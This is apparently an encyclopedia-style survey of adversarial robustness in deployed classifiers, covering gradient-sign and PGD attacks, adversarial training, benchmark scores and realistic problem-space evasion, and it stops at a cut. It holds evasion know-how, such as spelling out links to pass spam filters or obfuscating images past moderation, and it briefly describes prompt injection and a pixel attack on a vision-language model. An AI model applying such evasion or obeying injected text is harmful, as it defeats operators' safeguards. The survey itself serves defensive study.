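# Adversarial robustness of deployed machine-learning models against realistic attackers

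## Adversarial examples, attackers and deployed systems

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It matters wherever a model can block people from something they want. The oldest cases are spam filters, malware scanners and detectors of phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords). Newer ones include classifiers that remove abusive posts or read road signs. Research on attacks against learning systems goes back at least to 2004, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020). It became a large field about ten years later, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it.

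Most research since then has measured robustness with attacks that use the model's own parameters. Outsiders who attack a deployed model seldom have those parameters, and they can often change far more than a few pixels. Researchers and practitioners therefore disagree about how useful these measurements are to someone who runs a spam filter.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a sample that somebody has modified "very slightly" so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

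A definition between the two best suits the study of deployed systems. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, while the input keeps the meaning or function the attacker needs. The change may be as large and obvious as the attacker likes.

An attacker's changes to an input often don't need to be small. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, while an automated matching system looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen. Viewers can see the alteration but don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed. An imperceptible change would also work, but the pirate gains nothing from making it imperceptible. With malware, how the file looks to a person may not matter at all, because the file only has to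 run and do its damage.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and cost

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Without one, the claim that a model is robust has no definite meaning.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups attacks by goal: disrupting a service, extracting private information, or making the system give wrong outputs. Evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, belongs to the third group and is the concern here. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a different problem. An evasion attack is targeted if it seeks one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction disappears for a spam filter with two verdicts, because the only wrong verdict on a spam message is "not spam".

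*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists the training data, the features the model uses and the learning algorithm among the things an attacker may know. An attacker may know one of these without the others. Researchers usually simplify this to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the parameters. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, briefly notes that models whose developers publish the parameters are the most exposed to white-box attack. For a bank's fraud detector, the people with white-box access are mostly the bank's own staff.

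An outsider without the model's parameters can use a transfer attack or a query attack. In a transfer attack, the outsider trains or downloads a substitute model, uses white-box methods to build an adversarial example against it, and sends the result to the real target. This can work because models with different architectures and training data often make the same mistakes on the same adversarial examples. In a query attack, the outsider repeatedly sends an input to the target and adjusts it based on the answer, which requires a target that answers promptly and many times. The answers may be verdicts alone or numerical scores. Scores make the search easier because they show whether a change helped before the verdict flips.

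Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Much early work assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly into the classifier. An attacker targeting a system that uses a camera has to put an object in front of it. Kurakin and colleagues found, however, that a large fraction of their adversarial images still fooled an image classifier when photographed with a mobile phone.

Evtimov and colleagues borrow the principle of the work factor from computer security. Since perfect security is usually out of reach, this means judging a defence by how much effort an attack takes. The defence succeeds if that effort is more than the prize is worth. An attack that needs a projector, a week of an expert's time and the model's parameters may be feasible and still not be worth the trouble.

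### The gradient-sign step

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each feature increases.

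Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to use it, a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each feature's gradient, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

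A hypothetical spam filter turns each message into three numbers, multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and adds the products to a bias of −0.5 to get a score $s$. It then uses the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to convert the score into a probability of spam, and blocks any message with a probability above 0.5. A message with the features (1, 0.5, 1) scores 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the filter blocks it.

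To lower the score, the attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the step changes the features to (0.5, 1, 0.5). The new score is 1 − 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, the probability drops to 0.44, and the message passes.

For a logistic model, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the gradient-sign step is the most damaging change possible within the same limit. It lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. That sum also helps explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. If a linear model has $n$ features and its weights have average size $m$, one step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With three features the attacker needs a large $\varepsilon$, but with many thousands of pixels a tiny one is enough, because the small shifts all push the score in the same direction. In one of the group's experiments,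 a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on gradient-sign examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. Later evidence weakens this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were much less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random direction. The attack works on neural networks whether or not the explanation is right.

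### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step may end up somewhere less harmful than the first gradient suggested. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. It became the standard white-box attack largely through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The rule for one step is:

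$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $S$ contains the perturbations that the tester allows, $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\Pi$ projects the input back into the allowed region if a step takes it outside. In the usual case, where no feature may move more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, $\Pi$ clips any feature that has moved too far back to the limit. On the spam filter, PGD would reach the same corner as the single step, (0.5, 1, 0.5), because a logistic model's gradient never changes sign.

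PGD can miss the worst input. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs than PGD does, but allowed that there might be isolated worse inputs that such attacks would miss.

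The method carries over to newer kinds of model with little change. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* attacks PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The model is shown a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. With full access to the model, the attack adjusts the pixels to raise the raw score of "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" was ahead, and after twenty it led by 13.7 to 5.6.

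### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on a given input $x$. In the outer problem, the defender looks for parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $D$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so defenders use PGD to approximate the solution. Adversarial training follows from this formulation. Each training step generates new adversarial examples against the current model, then updates the parameters to classify them correctly.

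Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with the gradient-sign step, which takes less computation. Their network's error rate on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training, and *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of 8 to 10 times the resources.

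In adversarial retraining, a simpler procedure, the developer generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training set and trains again. The examples reflect the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have others. Data augmentation adds transformed or synthetic copies of training examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Developers usually choose transformations they expect to occur in use, such as shifting a picture slightly to the left. Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training instead uses inputs that would hardly ever occur naturally and that expose flaws in the model.

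Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be named because weak attacks have often made models look more robust than they are. Evtimov and colleagues observe that people who knew how a defence worked have consistently defeated defences with high robust accuracy. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

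When the number is accurate, though, it supports a strong conclusion. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in $S$, then none of them will fool the model, whether the attacker computes gradients, sends queries or guesses. This conclusion does not extend to perturbations outside $S$.

### Feature space and problem space

Suppose that the first feature in the spam example records whether a message contains a link, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The white-box attack got past the filter with a gradient-sign step that set this feature to 0.5, a value no real message can have. The spammer can't set it to 0 either, because the message is meant to get the recipient to click the link. With the feature fixed at 1, the best step of the same size gives (1, 1, 0.5). The score is then 0.75 and the probability of spam is 0.68, so the filter still catches the message.

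A model's feature space consists of the numerical vectors it receives. The problem space consists of the real objects from which software computes those vectors, such as messages, program files, web pages and road signs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the link between the two spaces as a function $\varphi$ that takes an object $z$ and returns a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. Attackers have to supply an object, so when a gradient attack produces only a vector, they still need to find an object that $\varphi$ maps to that vector.

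This is seldom a serious obstacle with images, because an attacker who controls the pixels can follow the gradient back to them. It usually is with software, because many different programs may share one vector, many vectors correspond to no working program, and $\varphi$ has no gradient to follow. Changes to an object also tend to alter features that the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a spammer who adds friendly sentences to a message to improve the value of one feature will change several others.

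Some attacks still adjust the vector, but only in ways the domain permits, for instance by leaving certain features unchanged. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these constrained feature-space attacks, and the step to (1, 1, 0.5) is a small example. A realistic attack, in the sense that matters to an operator, produces a working object that an actual attacker could make and would have reason to use. Pierazzi and colleagues give formal conditions for this.

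Suppose the toy filter's second feature measures how closely the wording resembles ordinary correspondence, and its third measures the share of capital letters in the subject line, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best a spammer can then do while keeping a recognised link is (1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5 and has a spam probability of 0.62. The filter therefore stops every message in which it detects a link, however the sender rewrites the rest. The gradient-sign test greatly overstated the filter's vulnerability to this kind of attacker.

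But the spammer might write the web address out in words or put it in a picture. The feature extractor then finds no link, though a willing reader can still follow the address. The vector becomes (0, 0.5, 1), the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, and the message goes through. The spammer has changed the first feature by 1, twice what the test allowed, without computing any gradients. The white-box test therefore overstated the risk from one kind of attack on this filter and did not cover another.

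Testers can also work in problem space, without gradients. One way is to write a metamorphic relation, a rule for how a model's output should change, or stay the same, when its input is transformed in a given way. For example, if a filter removes a comment that contains the word "idiot", it should also remove the same comment with "id1ot". Testers can report each violation to the developers as a failure. The error finding rate (EFR) is the share of generated test cases that the system misclassifies.

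### The model and the system around it

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a deployed model as one component of a machine-learning system, in which other software prepares the input and further software or people decide what to do with the output. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in, commonly use a separate process for anything that matches a known attack signature.

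Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, according to the same paper. The first detects automation, so it blocks anyone who sends trial inputs in rapid succession, as a query attack does. The second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and the third checks whether it behaves like a normal user. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of deep-learning classifier that researchers usually attack. Every layer combines models with handwritten rules, and a suspicious account may get a lower rate limit.

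A blocked attacker typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. The system may ban the user, remove the post, present a CAPTCHA or take no immediate action, and its response to the same input may vary. A query attack would therefore get very poor information from this system. Other systems add human review. For example, a commercial phishing detector in the same study sends pages with uncertain classifications to security analysts.

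All this suggests that systems are safer than their models. Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found partial support for this. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. The researchers therefore recommend that systems stop answering after several wrong inputs. But they also found vulnerabilities that no test of a single model would reveal, often arising from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next one acted on data outside the range it could handle.

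Generative models can be attacked in further ways. NVIDIA's traffic-light attack could also make the model answer "eject", a word that the designers of a stop-or-go application would probably not have planned for. The effect depends on the software that receives the word. Language models that process outside material are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in that material and the model follows it as an instruction. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, defines the term more broadly to include instructions that users type themselves. The trade publication SC Media gives the example of an instruction hidden in data that the model pulls from a public source. NIST treats this indirect form as a separate class of attack, and the attacker may need only to publish a web page.

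### What a white-box score is worth

Apruzzese and colleagues state the case against relying on white-box scores in their paper's title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection, where outsiders have no gradients, operators do not build the detectors for outsiders to query, and the features depend on one another so closely that few altered vectors are feasible. It describes gradient attacks as a powerful research tool, but argues that most defences against them take substantial resources and give very little protection. Evtimov and colleagues go further and challenge $S$ itself. They argue that the attackers who matter mostly cannot make small numerical changes to a model's input, and need not keep their changes small anyway.

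The opposing argument rests on an old security rule that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Parameters leak, attackers can use substitute models in place of the real one, and Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. Gradients may also matter less than the slogan implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who runs much the same search as a gradient attack but tries random changes and keeps the best. Gradients would save this attacker time, but repeated guessing may find the same weaknesses.

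Both sides can be right about different systems, because good and poor scores can mislead in different ways. A system with a good score resists attackers who stay within the tested set of changes, but a spammer who spells out a web address is already outside that set. A poor score proves that harmful vectors exist, but an attacker still has to find one, turn it into a working message or file, and get it past rate limits and reviewers. An operator needs evidence of how often real attackers manage this, and how often they use changes outside the tested set, to judge whether a white-box score, good or poor, predicts how the system will fare against them.

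## What white-box robustness benchmarks measure

A white-box benchmark fixes a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, for example every change that moves no pixel by more than a certain amount. It then estimates how many inputs a model would still classify correctly if someone applied the most harmful member of $S$ to each one. That share is the model's worst-case accuracy over $S$:

$$A_S = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in S\,\big]$$

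Here $f(x)$ is the label the model gives to input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $D$ is the source of the test inputs. $S$ includes leaving the input unchanged, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

### What the score bounds

An attack tries only some of the perturbations in $S$, so an input can pass even though a harmful perturbation exists. Robust accuracy under any one attack inside $S$ is therefore at least $A_S$, and weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues describe published scores as upper bounds that may be loose, whereas guaranteeing robustness requires a lower bound. They add that computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find an efficient method that always works.

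The same reasoning can reassure an operator, because accuracy against an attacker confined to $S$ can't fall below $A_S$. But the operator can rely on the published score only if it is close to $A_S$, and any error in it is an overestimate. The attacker's starting inputs also have to resemble the test data, because the score is an average over that data. A score of 75% means that a quarter of the test inputs have a harmful perturbation available to the attacker, and an attacker who can choose the starting inputs may look for ones like those.

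$A_S$ doesn't limit the damage from an attacker who can make changes outside $S$. It also doesn't show that such an attacker will do well, because people who can make large, crude changes often can't make precise small ones. $A_S$ still gives a bound only if the attacker can also make every change in $S$, in which case the worst case is at least as bad as $A_S$ indicates.

A hypothetical detector looks at screenshots of web pages and flags fake login pages for a bank. Under $S$, each pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One phisher darkens the whole page evenly, by no more than 8. Another replaces the bank's logo with the bank's name in typed text. The table gives invented figures for the share of fake pages that the detector flags before and after adversarial training.

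| Pages | Original detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 90% |
| Worst perturbation in $S$ | 40% | 70% |
| Darkened evenly (inside $S$) | 93% | 88% |
| Logo replaced by text (outside $S$) | 10% | 10% |

The benchmark score rises by 30 points, but neither phisher does worse. Even darkening was never close to the worst case, and it now gets more pages through because the retrained detector makes more mistakes on all kinds of fake pages. Removing the logo works as often as before. The definition of the score doesn't determine the result in the last row, though, and another detector that also scores 40% might recognise the typed name every time.

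### Hidden gradients

For several years, the main problem with robustness scores was that testers' attacks were too weak, often because the defence had broken the gradients the attacks relied on. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the image. A very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester records a high robust accuracy. But a change of 8 pushes some pixels over a rounding threshold, and some combination of these changes may still fool the network. An attacker can look for one by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent, by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended copy of the network, or by trial and error.

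Many published defences had weaknesses that their own tests missed. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one written with Anish Athalye in 2018, showed that 18 defences were less robust than first reported. These defences relied on standard optimisation procedures failing to find harmful inputs, but the inputs still existed.

One warning sign is hardness inversion, Gilmer and colleagues' term for a model scoring better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who has the model's parameters can ignore them and use a black-box attack, so a model that scores better against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks has almost certainly not been tested with a competent white-box attack. The same is true of a model that scores better when the attacker can succeed with any wrong label than when the attacker needs a particular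 one. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automated check of this kind that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to hide their gradients, although with only 12 cases the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%.

This history is the main reason researchers came to insist that testers have full access to the model and know how the defence works. A defence that works only because gradients vanish may do little against an outside attacker who doesn't use gradients. Adaptive white-box testing can expose this weakness before such an attacker finds it.

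The usual setup also assumes that the defender moves first, committing to a model that must then withstand every attack in $S$. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender is much better off if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train on them. Carlini and Wagner broke several methods for detecting adversarial examples in the setting where the defender moves first, but did not discuss whether those methods might have some value when the attacker does. In spam filtering, both sides keep adapting to each other, so a filter that fails the standard test might still be useful if its operator updates it quickly.

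### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An adaptive attack takes expert work for each new defence. The website of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, calls adaptive evaluations valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. The leaderboard's standard test is a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step length, and each tries to increase a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and uses the model's scores to decide which changes to keep. A defence that only hides its gradients may therefore stop the other three attacks but not Square.

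Under AutoAttack, a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks. Each attack on its own gives a figure at or above the worst-case accuracy, so taking the worst result for each image brings the estimate closer to the true value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, cite a large study in which AutoAttack lowered nearly all the originally published robustness figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind.

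People can design defences to beat a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that meet three restrictions, intended to keep out defences that disable gradient attacks without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its figure may be too high. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed five models with lower figures from their authors' own tests in place of AutoAttack's. These were only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower, so at least for those models, AutoAttack was nearly as effective as the authors' tests.

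Four weaker defences on the same list had ordinary accuracies between 89% and 94%, but their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were between 0% and 1.35%, about the same as a network with no defence. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results in July 2026, and the best scores are listed below. The limit applies to the change in each colour value, except in the second row, where it applies to the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

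| Image collection | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 overall | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four records belong to a 2024 method called MeanSparse. In the 2020 list, the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% on the first of these tests, and the leader scored 65.87%. So there has been real progress on a problem that many defences only appeared to solve, though the best model still fails on one CIFAR-10 image in four. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

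### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary models and found that papers on robustness seldom report this loss. For CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit, 41 robust models could be compared with ordinarily trained models of exactly the same architecture, and they were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. The typical ordinary model in that comparison was 96% accurate, so a loss of that size roughly triples its errors.

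A defence that adds errors on unaltered inputs makes it easier to carry out what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets the input wrong.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attackers turn up. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed within $S$, let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the ordinary accuracies of the undefended and the robust model, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be their accuracies under attack. If all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer of them when

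$$p\,(r_1-r_0) > (1-p)\,(c_0-c_1).$$

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% accuracy. If it fails on every attacked image, the MeanSparse model is the better choice once attackers perturb more than about 7% of the inputs, since 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28) ≈ 0.073. For ImageNet, where the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%, the threshold is about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for an earlier defence, with a threshold of 7.1%.

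A spam filter easily meets the 7% threshold because attackers send a large part of its traffic. But the calculation counts only attackers who use perturbations inside $S$. If they do something else and the robust model is no better at handling it, the left side of the inequality drops to zero, and the operator gets no benefit to offset the robust model's disadvantages.

### Do scores carry over to other changes?

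A high score might be a useful sign of robustness even where it gives no guarantee. Models that resist small pixel changes might also tend to resist other changes, and researchers can check this by testing many models on both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, did so with 706 robust image classifiers and about 60,700 evaluations. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. AutoAttack would have been too slow at this scale, so they used an attack about 32 times faster that gave similar results. They measured agreement between tests by $R^2$, the share of the variation in models' scores on one test that is explained by a straight-line fit to their scores on another. $R^2$ ranges from 0, where the first score does not help predict the second, to 1, where it predicts the second exactly.

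In one set of tests, Li and colleagues kept the perturbation limit the same but changed the pictures, for example by adding fog, blur or noise or by using newly collected photographs. $R^2$ was above 0.9 for most of these 23 shifts. The exceptions included noise, fog and contrast changes and two collections of unusual pictures. For these, the relationship weakened further when the researchers excluded the poorer models, so it was least reliable among the better models, which an operator would be most likely to choose.

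A strong correlation also does not measure the level of robustness. On CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy fell by 18 points on average when the pictures changed, and on ImageNet it fell by 27. A ten-point gain on the standard test brought a gain of about one point on ImageNet pictures with added fog. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with a perfect standard score and predicted only 66% on the changed CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on the changed ImageNet pictures. These predictions extrapolate well beyond any existing model, and a new training method could break the trend.

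The earlier RobustBench analysis also found a positive correlation, but according to the OODRobustBench website it covered only 39 models and three shifts. Ordinary accuracy cannot replace an adversarial test here. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that accuracy on standard test data predicts accuracy under many natural shifts, but not robustness to small worst-case perturbations, because normally trained models have almost none of that robustness.

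Li and colleagues' tests that kept the same images but changed the perturbations are more relevant to attackers. Robustness to small pixel changes predicted robustness to somewhat larger ones, or to ones measured by a different norm, with an $R^2$ above 0.7 in every setup. It also predicted robustness to ReColor, an attack that shifts an image's colours. It poorly predicted robustness to PPGD, an attack that limits changes by a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. For CIFAR-10 models trained under the 8/255 limit, $R^2$ was close to zero for LPA, which uses the same visual measure, and for StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

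Individual models' rankings changed considerably. The CIFAR-10 model ranked first on the standard test scored 70.7% there and averaged 35.8% across the six other attacks, while the model ranked 70th scored 53.8% and averaged 46.2%. When Li and colleagues combined these results with those on the changed pictures, the 70th-ranked model rose to third. Another model fell from 22nd to 57th because its robustness collapsed on noisy images.

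An operator who picked the model with the higher benchmark score could therefore end up with the worse one. In another of their comparisons, a network trained with PGD scored 49.4% on the standard test but averaged 19.1% on the four attacks that are not limited by a norm. A second network, trained against visually limited changes with a penalty for unstable outputs, scored 29.4% on the standard test and averaged 55.0% on those four attacks. The second network had an advantage because two of the four attacks use the kind of visual limit it was trained on. The two networks also had different architectures.

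Other studies have found similar results. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built an ImageNet test with four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training. *Auto-ART* reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points across different norms, averaged over ten models. That result needs some caution because the best of these models, supposedly the leaderboard's top ten as of March 2026, has a robust accuracy of 66.1%, well below the record in Bunzel's data.

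Li and colleagues' six attacks all optimise an image against the model, so the study compares perturbation sets while keeping the attacker's skill roughly constant. It doesn't show how well the models would hold up against someone who crops a picture or pastes text over it. But if robustness to changed pixel values doesn't carry over to slightly displaced pixels, an operator has little reason to assume it carries over to cropping.

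### The dispute over small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues examined the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may add a perturbation below some size limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that a person could not detect, and found no compelling example.

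In the examples these papers used most often, the attacker usually had an easier option. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. A driver who wants to avoid camera fines can try a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. If it works, a human reviewer can't read the plate either, whereas they could still read a subtly altered one. Malware authors can start from any program they like, rather than a random one from the defender's collection. The size limit also isn't a good measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms.

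Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits from Mądry and colleagues. At the time, nobody had broken it within its own limit, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by as much as they liked, accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, and kept trying new lines until the classifier got the digit wrong, which took a median of six tries. This second attack required no access to the model's parameters or training data and no knowledge of machine learning. Handwritten digits are a very simple case, but the defence that failed here was the best of its day against white-box attacks inside $S$.

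Ian Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper, which he co-wrote. His co-authors had argued that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends on whether attackers can find the errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Gradient-sign examples are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but anyone with access to a model's gradient can produce one immediately, and it may well work on other models too. On this view, if attackers are present often enough, it is reasonable to accept a few more ordinary errors in exchange for removing the predictable ones.

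Small perturbations also have a practical advantage. If no pixel has changed by more than 8/255, the tester can be fairly sure that the picture still shows the same object, so nobody has to check thousands of altered images. This makes false defences easier to expose. Because changes too small to notice preserve the content, an attacker with the model's parameters and full control of the pixels can use every perturbation in $S$, along with many larger ones. A model that fails against the perturbations in $S$ therefore also fails against this attacker, and the best CIFAR-10 model can achieve at most 75.28% against them.

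Others defend the work as basic research. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem whose solution might generalise. RobustBench lists uses outside security, such as making a model's decisions easier to interpret and adapting models to new tasks. In his 2021 slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini writes that he cares less about whether a defence is robust than about whether researchers learn something new from it. He also urges researchers to attack real systems, and notes that limits on perturbation size are irrelevant to malware.

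Gilmer and colleagues don't object to any of that, as long as researchers present such work as machine-learning research and not as a way to secure a product. The evidence since 2018 mostly supports them. Work on the toy problem has exposed many defences that don't work, but the best solutions have trained models directly on the benchmark's perturbations, and Li and colleagues' results show that the benefits spread unevenly.

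For security work, Gilmer and colleagues suggested collecting transformations that leave an image's content intact and keeping some out of training to stand in for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, built such a test at Google. Its 22 transformations, such as covering a photograph with icons, changing its texture or blending it into another picture, resemble methods the researchers had seen people use to get forbidden images past Google's filters. The researchers made each transformation as strong as they could while keeping at least 48 of 50 sample images recognisable. Developers may train on 19 of the transformations, and a model gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under all three of the others.

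Larger networks and pretraining on more data improved results on this test, but adversarial training against small perturbations did not. The test may overstate a model's robustness to a persistent attacker, because its transformations are fixed in advance rather than adjusted to each model. Even so, unadjusted transformations still work against commercial products. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tried seven simple transformations on three image-moderation services and, in a larger test of OpenAI's service, found that many verdicts changed at low or moderate strength.

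## Experiments on whether gradient-based training stops realistic attacks

Adversarial training on small pixel changes did not help image classifiers in Google's obfuscation test. For detectors of malware or malicious network traffic, gradient attacks run quickly, while realistic attacks are slow to build and run. If training on altered vectors made a detector robust to working malware, its developers would not need to produce such malware for training. Researchers can test this by training a model against one attack and then attacking it with another.

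### Conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack. First, the attacker must be able to make the change, a condition called available transformations. Adding code to a malicious program is usually safe, for example, but removing code may break it. Second, the altered object must keep the function the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers instead require both versions to pass a set of automated tests. Third, a person who inspects the object must take it for a genuine app, message or picture. Fourth, the change must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the deletion of program code that never runs.

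Earlier attacks often failed to meet one of these conditions. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one attack on Android malware detectors only added lines to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. A defender can undo this by removing unused permissions. Another attack moved code around inside apps but broke most of those it altered.

Whether an attack meets the conditions can depend on the system. For example, a message full of misspellings doesn't meet the preprocessing condition if the operator runs a spelling corrector first, but it may otherwise. Plausibility also matters little if nobody looks at the object.

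### From a vector back to an object

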